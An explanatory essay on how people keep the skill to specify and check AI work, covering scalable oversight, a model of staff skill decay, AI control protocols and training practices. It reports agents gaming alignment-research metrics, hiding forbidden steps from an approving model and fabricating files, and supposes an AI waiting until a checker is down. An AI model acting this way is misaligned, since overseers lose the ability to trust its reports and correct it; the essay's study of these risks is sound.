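If the accountant forgets which decisions the agent made, one company's books may suffer. If people who train and test AI models make the same mistake, it affects everyone who uses those models. Researchers developed scalable oversight methods for these people. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, describes the problem as "correctly rewarding intended behaviours" that people can't judge efficiently. Somebody has to work out which behaviours they intend before any method can reward them correctly.

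### Where people state what they want

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) compares several of these methods. In debate, two models argue for different answers and a person picks the winner. In iterated amplification, a person answers a hard question with help from copies of a model, and developers train the next model to imitate the result. In recursive reward modelling, people train models to help them evaluate the work of other models. The methods divide the judging differently, but each depends on a person's idea of a good answer, which can enter the process at four points.

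| Point | What people specify | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings used in training | Which of two answers is better | The model learns to produce whatever raters approve of |
| Written principles and rubrics | What makes an answer good in general | A grading model applies a rule to cases its writers never imagined |
| The question put to a debate or critique | What the models should argue about | They argue about whether the totals agree, when the person needed to know whether every payment was genuine |
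| Final acceptance | Whether the result does the job | Nobody notices that a requirement is missing |

Rating an answer instructs the model as well as checking its work, because developers use the ratings to train the model to produce more work like the preferred answer. Thousands of hurried ratings therefore act as a specification that nobody has written down or reviewed.

Written principles are easier to inspect, but they leave gaps too. In its constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to consider standards that a person wouldn't think to mention, so Claude has to supply part of the specification itself. Shankar and colleagues found that people revise their criteria as they grade results. If a model grades with a rubric instead, the people who wrote the rubric may never see the answers that would have changed their minds.

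### How one wrong guess can pass every check

Suppose the accountant's company sets up a more careful system. One copy of a model turns the accountant's request into a full specification, another writes the script, a third tests it, and a fourth criticises the tests. The accountant didn't mention old cheques in the request. The first copy treats an uncashed cheque as a timing difference however old it is, and the other copies work from that specification. The script classes a ten-month-old cheque as a timing difference, the tests count that as correct, and the fourth copy finds that the tests match the specification. The accountant receives a report that everything passed.

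Extra checks normally help because they miss different things. If three independent checks each miss 10% of errors, only 0.1% of errors get past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). But if all three use the same document as their standard, an error in that document gets past all of them, and would get past a fourth check that used it too. Using another company's model as the critic may not solve this. Gan and Gan warn that a human reviewer and a second model can both rely on the same incorrect reference material.

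Debate has a better chance of exposing the gap, because raising the question of how old a timing difference can be could help a model win by revealing a flaw. The accountant would probably know the answer once the question came up. The problem is harder when the judge has no view of their own, for instance about how large a difference deserves attention. The judge may then take the standard itself from the debate, adopting whichever threshold the models defend more persuasively.

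Models can also ask the user for clarification. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model can send the user a question and continue work that doesn't depend on the reply. If no reply comes, it makes sensible assumptions where appropriate but waits for the user on consequential decisions. This should prevent many wrong guesses, but the model still has to guess which decisions the user would consider consequential.

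*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) raises the same problem for AI agents that do alignment research, the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend. Some of this research consists of fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise, so even if the agents don't sabotage it, they could make systematic errors that neither they nor their human colleagues notice. Developers would then be confident that they had aligned the next model when they hadn't. That is worse than a research programme that visibly fails, because developers who know they have no solution can at least wait.

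There is some evidence that AI reviewers lean towards approval. *SoundnessBench* (2026) compared models' verdicts on 327 research proposals with experts' judgements. On average, the models approved 91.2% of the proposals that experts considered sound but rejected only 35.2% of those that experts considered weak. A more aggressive prompt raised the second figure to 85.0%. But the models' combined score for both kinds of proposal rose only from 48.7% to 56.6%, so they probably also rejected many sound proposals. The prompt seems to have made the models more suspicious without making them much better at telling good research from bad, so someone still has to judge the proposals they flag.

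In early experiments on scalable oversight in 2022, Bowman and colleagues tested AI assistance on evaluation tasks that people find difficult. Gan and Gan point out that this kind of research takes human ability as given. That is reasonable in a short experiment, which measures what the AI adds to people's existing skills. But it can't show how well the same arrangement would work after people had spent years relying on the AI.

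### Why a better checker makes skill worth less

Gan and Gan's economic model, in which organisations with better automated checkers pay for less staff practice, is about those later years. It treats checking as a problem of telling signal from noise. Faulty work tends to look more suspicious than sound work, but the two overlap, so staff have to choose how suspicious something must look before they raise an alarm. In the example, they choose a level at which 5% of sound work sets off a false alarm. How many errors they catch then depends on how far apart faulty and sound work look, which Gan and Gan measure with a quantity called d′ ("d-prime"). In their example, its square is a sum:

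d′² = 0.25 + K + C

Here 0.25 is the evidence available to people with no special training, K is the skill of the staff, and C is the evidence from the checker. The share of errors caught is

Φ(d′ − 1.645)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and 1.645 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate. C is 2.25 for the weakest checker in the example, 16 for the strongest, and 0 when the checker is down.

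These formulas show what an extra unit of skill is worth. Take staff who have one unit and could train until they have two.

| Checker | Errors caught with one unit of skill | Errors caught with two units | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not working | 29.9% | 44.2% | 14.3 points |
| Weakest | 58.9% | 68.3% | 9.4 points |
| Strongest | 99.4% | 99.6% | 0.2 points |

The training costs the same in every row, but with the strongest checker it has almost no benefit on an ordinary day because so few errors are left to catch. A sensible manager therefore pays for less of it, even though it would be very valuable if the checker failed.

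Gan and Gan then work out how much skill three organisations, each with a different checker, would choose to maintain, and what happens when the checker fails after working normally for a long time.

| | Weakest checker | Middle checker | Strongest checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill that staff keep | 5.12 | 2.46 | 0.48 |
| Routine work kept for practice | 100% | 31% | None |
| Errors caught while the checker works | 86.8% | 91.1% | 99.3% |
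| Errors caught when it first fails | 75.0% | 50.0% | 21.5% |
| Errors caught five periods later | 77.1% | 69.7% | 62.6% |
| Errors caught ten periods later | 77.8% | 74.6% | 71.5% |

When the strongest checker fails, its organisation's staff catch only slightly more errors than untrained people, who would catch 12.6%. They recover because the organisation starts retraining at once, but most of the damage may happen in the first few periods.

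Gan and Gan chose the inputs for illustration, including a 15% loss of skill each period and a checker that is down a fifth of the time in the long run. The table also compares three organisations, so it doesn't show one organisation declining from 75.0% to 21.5%.

The organisation with the strongest checker may have made a reasonable choice. Over a long period that includes checker failures, it misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the organisation with the weakest checker. It does worse only when the checkers fail, missing 41.3% of errors compared with 23.0%. For ordinary mistakes, which are equally likely on any day, most people would accept weaker staff to get the better checker.

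The choice looks worse if errors cluster when the checker is down. A software update might disable the checker and introduce new errors at the same time. An AI system working against its developers could also wait until the checker is down, when 78.5% of errors get through. Gan and Gan don't model such an AI, but they calculate the cost of keeping staff who can always catch at least half of the errors. This minimum standard adds about 15% to costs for the organisation with the strongest checker and nothing for the other two.

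They apply the idea to AI control, a set of methods for safely using models that developers don't trust. In some of these methods, a weaker but trusted model picks out suspicious work for people to audit, and researchers assume that an audit reveals any successful attack. If the auditors lose skill, these methods become less safe, even with the same monitoring model and number of audits. To catch 99% of attacks while the monitor was down, the organisation with the middle checker would need 6.3 times the skill it keeps.

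Organisations underinvest in skill more when others bear some of the harm from their errors. With the middle checker, an organisation that bears 30% of the harm keeps 0.57 units of skill instead of 2.46, and when the checker fails, it catches 23% of errors instead of 50%. AI developers may be in this position, since many of the people a faulty model could harm are not their customers.

The central result depends on human skill and the checker supplying separate evidence about the same errors, and on staff knowing when the checker has stopped working. If a tool instead makes expert interpretation more valuable, a better tool could give organisations a reason to train people more. The result can also fail if the checker is weak and the organisation only tolerates a false alarm rate below about 2.3%.

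That last assumption is the least realistic when the error is a wrong guess about intent. Suppose the automated checker is excellent at comparing the accountant's script with its specification, but the specification has no age limit for cheques. For this kind of error, C has been 0 from the beginning, but every other test passes and nobody thinks the checker is down. Nobody starts retraining, so the recovery shown in the table doesn't happen. Gan and Gan suggest testing the checker on new cases to reveal silent failures, but someone has to think of including an old cheque.

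### Why retraining may come too late

Even when everyone knows the checker has failed, new training takes time to help. In Gan and Gan's example, training takes four periods to take effect, and staff need at least 1 unit of skill but lose 10% of their skill each period.

| Skill when the checker fails | One period later | Two periods later | Three periods later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.000 | 0.900 | 0.810 | 0.729 |
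| 1.372 | 1.235 | 1.111 | 1.000 |

Starting with 1.372 units is just enough. In general, if a share q of skill survives each period and training takes L periods to take effect, the organisation must start with 1/q^(L−1) times the minimum. With the same rate of loss and an eight-period delay, it would need to start with about 2.09 times the minimum.

These rates are again made up. The reserve would be smaller if some staff were already in training, or if checking by hand during the failure restored skill sooner than in the example. An organisation that can postpone its decisions until the checker works again may need no reserve.

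Evidence from pilots suggests that cognitive skills fade faster than physical ones, but no study has measured how quickly people lose the ability to specify what a system should do, or how long they take to regain it. Without those measurements, a developer that promises to put people back in charge if its AI reviewers prove unreliable can't yet calculate how many people should keep practicing the skill.

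### How weak approvals could reach the next model

Mitchell and colleagues argue that skill loss could affect both the work an overseer is checking and how developers train later models, which would make it more worrying. Their position paper's main claim is that "oversight degrades the overseer". The user of an agent has to pursue a goal, follow a fast stream of plans and actions, and approve steps, all at the same time. People get tired and start approving by habit. As they do less of the work themselves, they look for evidence and compare explanations less often, so they get less practice at the reasoning needed to spot mistakes.

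Overseers' approvals may become training data, since developers commonly train models on human feedback. Developers also often evaluate agents by how many tasks the agents complete and how often users object. A tired overseer might accept a plan because it reads well, when an alert one would question it. If a developer counts that approval as a success, training can favour confident summaries and simplified plans that people skim. The developer would then have unintentionally made the next model harder to oversee.

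Suppose an agent reconciling the January accounts can either report that they agree or list 14 items and explain why each might need attention. The accountant approves the first report in a minute and sends back three questions about the second. Those questions are the useful part for oversight, but if the developer treats them as a sign of dissatisfaction, the model learns to write the first kind of report.

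Some evidence supports parts of this loop. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which people preferred and trusted models that validated them more often, and another study in which people rated conversations favourably even as their beliefs or actions became less aligned with reality. Both show that approval can be a poor measure of whether an interaction served someone well. Mitchell and colleagues also cite agents that hid their failures, for example by fabricating files. A model that learned which failures people overlook could pass review without doing better work.

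But the loop as a whole is a hypothesis, and they call it "potential". To confirm it, researchers would have to show that overseers approve worse work as they lose skill, that developers train on those approvals, and that people find the resulting model harder to check. No study has followed all these steps. A developer could interrupt the loop by comparing approvals with an independent measure of the work's quality, as Mitchell and colleagues recommend.

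Developers increasingly use feedback from AI models in training. Mitchell and colleagues think this further weakens the corrective role of human feedback, but it also gives a tired user's careless approval less influence. The written principles that the AI raters apply would matter more, so a mistake in writing them could do more harm.

The evidence also doesn't establish that oversight degrades the overseer. Trials show that people often learn less when AI does the work. The Polish colonoscopy study found that unaided performance got worse, but it can't establish that lost skill was the cause. Some kinds of oversight probably give people practice. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans they saw, and someone who rejects a plan has to compare it with what they want. Whether supervising agents weakens a person's judgement probably depends on whether they spend the day comparing plans with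 what they want or approving commands.

Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise partway through a longer plan. The second is that better explanations will solve the problem. They reply that people seldom study explanations closely and may trust a wrong one. The third is that well-aligned models won't need much oversight. They reply that this relies on future advances, and that training on people's preferences won't produce such models if people prefer outputs that make them less sceptical.

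If a model reliably inferred what people want, and asked when it couldn't, overseers would have many fewer mistakes to catch. But people would need a way to test whether a model was that reliable, and the test would have to include their own judgement of its guesses.

### Whether the AI can make up for what people lose

Another reply is that the overseer can be judged together with the AI. If the two catch more errors together than the person did unaided, some loss of individual skill may be acceptable. Gaube and colleagues use the term "synergy" for the best version of this, in which the person and the AI together outperform either one alone. In Gan and Gan's example, too, the organisation with the most effective checker misses the fewest errors overall.

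Synergy is also harder than the other two goals Gaube and colleagues describe, taking over from a failed system and detecting its errors, because the person has to correct the AI when it is wrong and leave it alone when it is right. Adding a person doesn't guarantee an improvement. In Merali's experiment, people working with the strongest models did worse than those models alone. Gaube and colleagues list the overseers' own knowledge and skills among the conditions for effective oversight.

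Measuring joint performance also requires a standard. If the accountant and the agent produce lists that meet every written criterion, their joint score is perfect even though the old cheque is still among the timing differences. Joint performance is therefore a good answer to worries about execution, but a much weaker one to worries about deciding what counts as success.

A more ambitious reply is that people will stop specifying details, as programmers stopped writing assembly language, but can state larger goals instead. A researcher might say "make this model less deceptive" and leave the experiments to agents. Two studies from August 2026 show how well this works in AI safety research.

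### Where people had already defined success

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked AI agents to reduce ten known faults of language models, including deception, sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and unsupported claims. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read earlier research, proposed training methods and tested them on a small open model. The agents shared their results and worked until they stopped making progress, for at most 48 hours.

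The agents reduced all ten faults. In every case, their top-ranked method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. The selected methods kept working on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

Chen and colleagues also gave 28 researchers, with an average of two and a half years in AI safety, up to eight hours each to propose methods for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. The comparison was unequal because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Perhaps more informatively, 30 runs in which agents started from a researcher's idea did no better than 30 in which they chose their own direction. The agents didn't seem to need people's advice about method on these problems.

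They did need a very good specification, which Chen and colleagues had written. It defined each fault as a particular behaviour. Deception, for example, meant stating under pressure something the model privately knows to be false. The specification also included three to five tests for each fault, required that general ability not fall significantly, and banned using test data or copying a stronger model's behaviour.

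Even the way they combined the scores was a decision about what they wanted. For each test, they measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score a method had closed:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

They then took the geometric mean across tests. Suppose a method closes 81% of the gap on one test and 1% on another. The ordinary average is 41%, but the geometric mean is √(0.81 × 0.01), or 9%. An agent therefore can't score well by mastering one test and neglecting the rest, and a method that makes no progress on even one test scores zero.

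This care mattered because when agents worked on a single test, the improvement didn't carry over to other situations. A less careful researcher with the same agents could have watched the score rise for two days and ended up with a model that had learned little beyond that test.

Monitoring detected cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, which good scores alone wouldn't have revealed. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method hoping for a lucky score, and some built training data to imitate the test. Others hid a forbidden step from the program that approved their code. That program ran on Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as the agents, so it could have missed the same mistakes they did.

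Chen and colleagues similarly conclude that people should choose or build the tests, agents should search for promising methods on a scale that people can't match, and people should then refine those methods. An agent cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers earned $150, so laboratories will be under strong pressure to hand the search to agents. The study supports the idea that people can specify goals at a higher level, provided they can turn those goals into tests as demanding as the study's.

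### Where people have to decide what is worth doing

Someone also has to choose which problems deserve a test. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured part of that judgement by having models choose between pairs of AI safety research proposals. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of the 92 pairs. The paper estimates that other researchers would agree on 77%.

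Random guessing would score 50%, and each model's margin of error is about 10 points either way, so even the best result is only slightly better than guessing. Almost all the models were statistically close to chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the leaders on general tests of agents. So a model can lead on other work without showing much of this kind of judgement. With so few pairs, though, it is hard to rank the models. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap with researchers, and Fable 5 already reached 69% on 74 pairs of proposals that answered different research questions.

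The experts also often disagreed. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and four researchers scored each set separately, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. Their estimated agreement was 53% before the discussions. It rose to 68% when Baig and colleagues used the revised scores and kept only judgements that researchers felt strongly about, and to 77% when they also kept only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points out of five. So people are ahead of the models mainly on the clearest cases, after discussing them.

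Some early disagreements arose because one researcher had misread a proposal, and others were real differences over whether a technique would work. This is encouraging for specification because it suggests people can improve their shared judgement quite quickly by explaining their views to each other. It also shows how unreliable a single overseer's first opinion can be.

*TASTE* may understate what both the researchers and the model can do. One commenter on its LessWrong announcement estimated that researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and noted that Fable 5 apparently did little reasoning and couldn't search the web. The labels also record what researchers preferred, and nobody carried out the projects to see which succeeded, so a model with better judgement than the researchers would lose points for disagreeing with them.

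*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu et al., 2026) complicates the hope that people will supply the broad goals and models the details. The study had models read the research literature up to 2025 and propose projects, then compared over 90,000 proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched researchers on broad directions, the part people were supposed to supply, but fell far behind on concrete approaches. But matching what researchers did next doesn't show that a model can identify what they should do, because it can learn a field's popular topics without learning which of them matter to the person it works for.

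These studies suggest that people can safely stop specifying much of the method when they have strong tests, but that choosing and building those tests still takes judgement. They don't show whether people will keep that judgement. The researchers in both August studies had already done safety research. A newcomer whose agents run all the experiments may see more results than those researchers did and still not learn why a single test can be misleading. As with Bainbridge's plant operators, the next generation may lack the skill.

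### What the EU AI Act asks of overseers

European law already requires high-risk AI systems to have competent overseers. Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, as Gan and Gan summarise it, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, including by being aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. According to Mitchell and colleagues, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the system's output, and override or disregard it, among other things.

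These duties apply to high-risk systems, so they would probably not cover the accountant's script. They also concern supervising a system whose purpose is already set, so an overseer could meet all of them without ever asking whether the system has the right goal.

Gan and Gan also point out that the Act doesn't specify how overseers should maintain their competence once AI does the routine work, or how anyone should verify that they would still be competent when part of the system is unavailable. For example, a hospital might assign a senior radiologist to oversee software that looks for bleeding in brain scans. The radiologist could be fully competent when appointed, then spend three years confirming the software's findings. If the software then missed a bleed, the radiologist would still hold the same qualifications but might have lost the skill needed to catch the error.

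## Practices that may preserve the skill

Researchers and companies have tried several practices that might keep overseers competent, though most were trying to get better results from the AI and tested for that. A practice can preserve a skill only if the person still does the work that exercises it, and some of these practices give part of that work to the AI.

### Agents that ask about decisions

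People get little practice at finding out what they want if an agent settles every open question without telling them. *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues, 2026) presents a programming tool that raises those questions first. The user types a goal, and Aporia responds with yes-or-no questions about how the software should behave, giving arguments for each answer. It keeps the decisions in an editable list, writes tests for each one, and starts programming only when the user tells it to.

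In the paper's illustration, a man building a website to manage conference papers wants to limit who can see what. A question from Aporia about whether to hide reviewers' names from authors reminds him that reviewers shouldn't see authors' names either.

Fourteen programmers, six of them professionals, spent 25 minutes on one task with Aporia and 25 on another with Claude Code. Both tools used the same underlying model. The programmers made about three times as many decisions with Aporia as with Claude Code. Afterwards, without looking at the code, they described the rules their program followed. With Aporia, 4.7% of these rules contradicted the code, compared with 12.1% with Claude Code. For example, one participant wrote that people unconnected with a paper could see nothing of it, when they could open the PDF.

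Some Claude Code users first thought about their design when they filled in this survey. Seven expressed doubts while doing so, and one admitted, "I was not careful enough to approve the plan."

But Aporia also takes over part of the skill. One participant found it less effort because they didn't have to think about whether there were decisions to make. Its users practise making decisions but get less practice at noticing when one is needed. The accountant would need that ability if an agent failed to ask about the second rent payment. Kasibatla and colleagues didn't test anyone without an AI tool, so they can't say whether the ability to notice decisions strengthens or weakens.

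An assistant's questions can also make people check its recommendations less. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock, each with three firm requirements. The assistant first asked half of the participants two questions about their preferences. Everyone received three recommendations, two of which broke a requirement. For example, the assistant might ask whether the person wanted to install the lock themselves, then recommend one that fit their answer but would take two weeks to arrive, when the brief said it had to be in place within a week.

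| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reading the recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct recommendations accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty recommendations accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Faulty recommendations where the person named the fault | 38% | 30% (not significant) |

People who had answered questions felt better understood and saw less need to double-check. They accepted 60% of the faulty recommendations when the fault involved a topic the assistant had asked about, compared with 43% when it was elsewhere. They may have felt that the topic was settled, or seeing their own preference in the answer may have reassured them. The experiment can't separate these explanations. The choices were also hypothetical, and people spending their own money might check more carefully.

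An agent that asks an accountant how to treat rent will probably get the rent rule right, but the accountant may then only skim the rent lines for other mistakes. Zheng and colleagues suggest that assistants show which requirements they have checked, and check their own work most carefully on the topics they asked about.

Shihipar's guide for Anthropic recommends having Claude interview the user one question at a time, starting with questions whose answers would change the design. Shihipar also asks for plans that begin with the decisions a person is most likely to change and leave routine work to the end. This saves the user's attention for the choices that matter, provided the model identifies them correctly.

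### Training people to state requirements

The evidence for training is stronger, because researchers have tested the prompts people wrote before and after it. Ma and colleagues randomly assigned 30 novices to one of two kinds of training. In the tests, participants saw examples of a small application, such as a customised game of tic-tac-toe, and wrote a prompt to recreate it.

One group spent 40 minutes with a tutor that pointed out missing and mistaken requirements. When a requirement was vague, the tutor could show them a program built on a deliberate misreading of it. For "Use keys to move pieces", it might show a version of Tetris in which the pieces could move upwards. The other group watched a 20-minute tutorial on prompting and then practised with ChatGPT.

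The first group's average score, which combined the quality of their requirements with the quality of the output, rose from 21.9% to 40.9%. The second group's rose by 0.7 points. People who had the tutor left out fewer requirements (3.2 each, down from 5.6), though they got slightly more of them wrong. Running the second group's prompts through an automatic prompt improver raised that group's gain to only 7.3 points. The improver could add common requirements but not unusual ones. For example, it never added an instruction to cross out the winning cells unless the person had asked for that.

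The second group's lack of progress, like the image experiment by Jahani and colleagues, is a reason to doubt that people learn to specify tasks just by using AI. The group's members found ChatGPT too unpredictable to learn from. When they could revise a prompt, five of the 15 changed nothing and eight changed only the wording or other superficial details.

Even after training, the average score was well under half, and nobody retook the test later. The tutor also relied on a complete list of the right requirements, which nobody has in real work. Participants described an existing application, so they practised stating requirements without having to work out what they wanted.

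*Prompt Coach* (Mehra, Singi and colleagues, 2026) describes a tutor that generates code from a developer's prompt without showing it, looks for what would go wrong, and asks the developer about it. For example, if the code would fail on an empty list, the tutor asks what the program should do with one. Fifteen professional developers at Accenture, a consulting company, wrote three prompts, spent an hour with the tutor, and then wrote three more without it. GPT-4.1 scored the prompts out of 100 on eight qualities.

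| Quality | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All eight combined | 63.04 | 71.69 |
| Clarity | 79.87 | 79.71 |
| Stating constraints | 50.51 | 66.49 |
| Handling errors and edge cases | 52.56 | 68.67 |

The overall gain was 13.7%. Developers already wrote clearly, and their omissions were mostly limits and unusual cases. Years of programming experience were almost unrelated to their first scores (correlation of 0.11), so ordinary programming doesn't seem to teach this skill.

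The study had no control group, so some of the gain could come from practice or from easier tasks in the second round. The scorer also used the same model and instructions as the tutor, so people may partly have learned what that scorer rewards. "Constraints" here meant things like speed and security, and an accountant could score well on those without saying whether the agent may post entries.

### Writing the specification before the code

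Some teams now have developers and agents write a specification before any code, a practice called spec-driven development. This should give people practice at setting acceptance criteria, since somebody has to say what counts as done before the code exists. In *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 practitioners, eight of whom made tools for spec-driven development. Many used the practice selectively, mainly for new features. They reported that agents behaved more reliably, but that planning and review took more effort. They mostly compared the code with the specification when they finished a change, so the two could stop matching later.

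Requiring a specification doesn't guarantee that a person writes it. *Is This Code Mine?* (2026) examined student projects in which agents could write the specification as well as the code. Acceptance criteria appeared in 91% of the specifications that agents added, compared with 73% of those with no declared agent. The agents' specifications were also longer, with a median of 677 words against 197. Yet one student got a specification by typing "you can write the spec", and another used 66 words to request one for every part of an application. A teacher who graded only the documents could easily give the best marks to students who did very little of the specifying themselves.

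In 14% of cases, the specification entered the project in the same saved change as the code it described. Some of these specifications may have been written after the code, which would give the student no practice at deciding anything in advance.

When an AI drafts the specification, how much practice the person gets depends on what they do before approving it. Someone who compares the draft with what they want, and sends it back when it's wrong, practises judgement but not coming up with criteria. It is also hard to notice what a thorough-looking draft leaves out. People may get even less practice from tests that an agent writes. Eleven of the 14 people in the Aporia study said they didn't always engage with the tests that the tools had written, and one saw them as a way for the agent to check itself.

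No trial seems to have compared people who write specifications with people who approve them. In the meantime, people can take the quick precaution of listing their own acceptance criteria before opening the agent's draft. Comparing the list with the draft shows them which criteria they forgot and which the agent missed. If they keep the lists, they also have a record of how well they specify tasks unaided.

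### Explaining the result before accepting it

A person who has to explain the AI's work must at least read it. *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (Sankaranarayanan, 2026) tested this requirement with 78 novice programmers, who had up to 90 minutes to build a web page for choosing courses. A third worked without AI, a third used an AI coding assistant freely, and a third had to explain each substantial piece of AI-written code before they could add it to their program. A second model graded the explanations, rejected any that only restated the code, and asked guiding questions until the person could say why the code worked.

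The researcher then switched off the AI and planted a bug in everyone's program. Courses now seemed to save but vanished when the user refreshed the page. Participants had half an hour to fix it.

| | No AI | Unrestricted AI | AI with required explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of the finished program | 65.2% | 92.4% | 89.1% |
| Time spent building it | 88 minutes | 48 minutes | 65 minutes |
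| People who fixed the bug without AI | 18 of 26 | 6 of 26 | 16 of 26 |

People who had to explain the code built programs about as good as the unrestricted group's, and far more of them could repair their programs afterwards. This is the most encouraging result for any of these practices, but the real benefit is probably smaller. Each time, the tool asked people how the code handled "state updates" (changes to the information the program keeps track of), and the planted bug was a fault in those updates. Most people in this group who fixed the bug said they knew where to look only because of the explanations. A bug in another part of the program would be a fairer test, and so would a repair a month later.

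Shihipar uses a voluntary version. After a long session, Claude writes a report and a quiz on what it changed, and Shihipar accepts the code only after answering every question correctly. This should help a person understand what the code does, but the model that made the assumptions also writes the questions, so the quiz may not cover a wrong assumption. The accountant would learn more by making up a few awkward cases, predicting what the script should do with each, and running it.

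### Rules that require practice

The law requires people in some professions to keep practising. According to Gan and Gan, a licensed operator of an American nuclear reactor must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter. An operator who falls short has to complete 40 hours under supervision before returning to the job. Operators also take an operating test every year and rehearse specified emergencies, on a simulator if necessary. American airline pilots must have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days.

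Rules that require practice are easy to enforce, but they may not cover the skill that is fading. Requiring pilots to make three landings does little to maintain their ability to navigate without a computer, the skill that gave pilots the most trouble in Casner and colleagues' experiment. A reactor operator can spend a shift watching a plant that runs itself, so the annual test and the rehearsals are essential. Encouragement alone is even weaker than a rule. In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often. Three years later, government auditors found that the agency was poorly placed to determine how often pilots did so.

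Gan and Gan propose adapting three parts of the reactor rules for people who check automated work: a minimum amount of unaided checking, a regular unaided test, and a supervised return for anyone who falls below the minimum. They would base that minimum on how many errors people need to catch rather than on hours. Practice can also be simulated. In medical education, simulations with deliberate practice have taught some skills better than traditional clinical training.

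The accountant's company could have someone reconcile one month in each quarter by hand. That would give them practice in checking and keep their knowledge of the accounts fresh. To practise specifying tasks, the accountant would also have to write a full brief for some new task without an agent's help, and have a colleague look for what is missing.

### Testing people with planted errors

An organisation can find out whether its practice is working by planting errors and seeing who notices. In Gan and Gan's procedure, the organisation first decides which kind of error people must be able to catch, and what information they would have if the automatic checker failed. It then plants known errors of that kind among verified cases and has people review them with and without the checker. It has to count false alarms as well as missed errors, because someone who rejects everything would catch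 every error.

The two rates give d′, the measure of how well a person tells faulty work from sound work:

d′ = z(share of errors caught) − z(share of sound work flagged)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, with 50% at zero. Suppose reviewers flag 5% of sound work in both tests.

| | Errors caught | d′ | d′² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the checker | 50.0% | 1.645 | 2.71 |
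| With the checker | 91.1% | 2.993 | 8.96 |

In Gan and Gan's model, the d′² scores of separate sources of evidence add up. People score 2.71 alone and 8.96 with the checker, so the checker contributes 6.25. The organisation can compare this with the checker's score when it works alone on the same cases. If the checker alone scored 9, people using it should score 11.71 and catch about 96% of errors. Catching only 91% would suggest either that they defer to the checker when they know better or that their evidence overlaps with the checker's.

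The tests have to be fairly large. With 100 faulty cases and 100 sound ones, the standard error of d′ is about 0.25. If reviewers seem to catch half of all errors and their true false-alarm rate is 5%, the true share they catch could be from about 31% to 69%. A test of this size can show that they fall short of a 90% target, but it can't detect a slight decline since the last test. Increasing the sound cases to 400 reduces the standard error to 0.16. A small company would have to pool results over several people or years. To learn how fast the skill fades, it would also need to record how much unaided work each person had done between tests.

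Planted errors measure only the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant, but the method could extend to specification itself. The organisation could remove a requirement from a good brief, such as the ban on posting entries, and see who notices. It should include some complete briefs too, so that people can't score well by saying that every brief is missing something.

### Extra work that people skip

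All of these practices take time, and people avoid extra work when they see no point in it. In Sankaranarayanan's trial, the explanations added 16 minutes to a 48-minute job, and 72% of the people who had to write them called the requirement annoying or an obstacle. Most of the explanations the grader rejected only repeated the prompt or the names in the code. One participant in the Aporia study admitted to "just kind of clicking yes" on some questions.

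Making the AI less helpful isn't a reliable way to preserve the skill. *Adaptive Scaffolding Needs Contingency* (2026) compared three assistants on programming tasks with 131 adults: an unrestricted one, a tutor that only asked questions, and an adaptive tutor that gave more help when the learner got stuck. Learners often didn't answer the questions. The question-only tutor frustrated them more than the adaptive tutor did, and it gave away the full answer in one session in six, compared with one in sixteen for the adaptive tutor.

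People are often right to skip these practices. Several participants told Kasibatla and colleagues that they would want Aporia's questions for critical work or when they were unsure what they wanted, but an ordinary agent for small edits. Ma and colleagues warn that a model that asks about every vague instruction soon becomes tedious. Making an experienced developer explain a colour change on a web page wastes time and teaches people to treat the explanations as a formality.

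But annoyance is a poor guide to which practices are useless. Many of the novices who disliked explaining their code didn't realize it had helped until something broke and the AI was gone. With a good agent, that might not happen for years. Someone who drops a practice because nothing has gone wrong needs an occasional test to tell whether they still have the skill or just haven't needed it.

An organisation could reduce the work by asking people to explain only a random sample of changes, plus any that would be hard to reverse. People wouldn't know in advance which changes they would have to explain, so they would have some reason to read them all. Nobody has tested whether explaining one change in ten preserves as much understanding as explaining every change.
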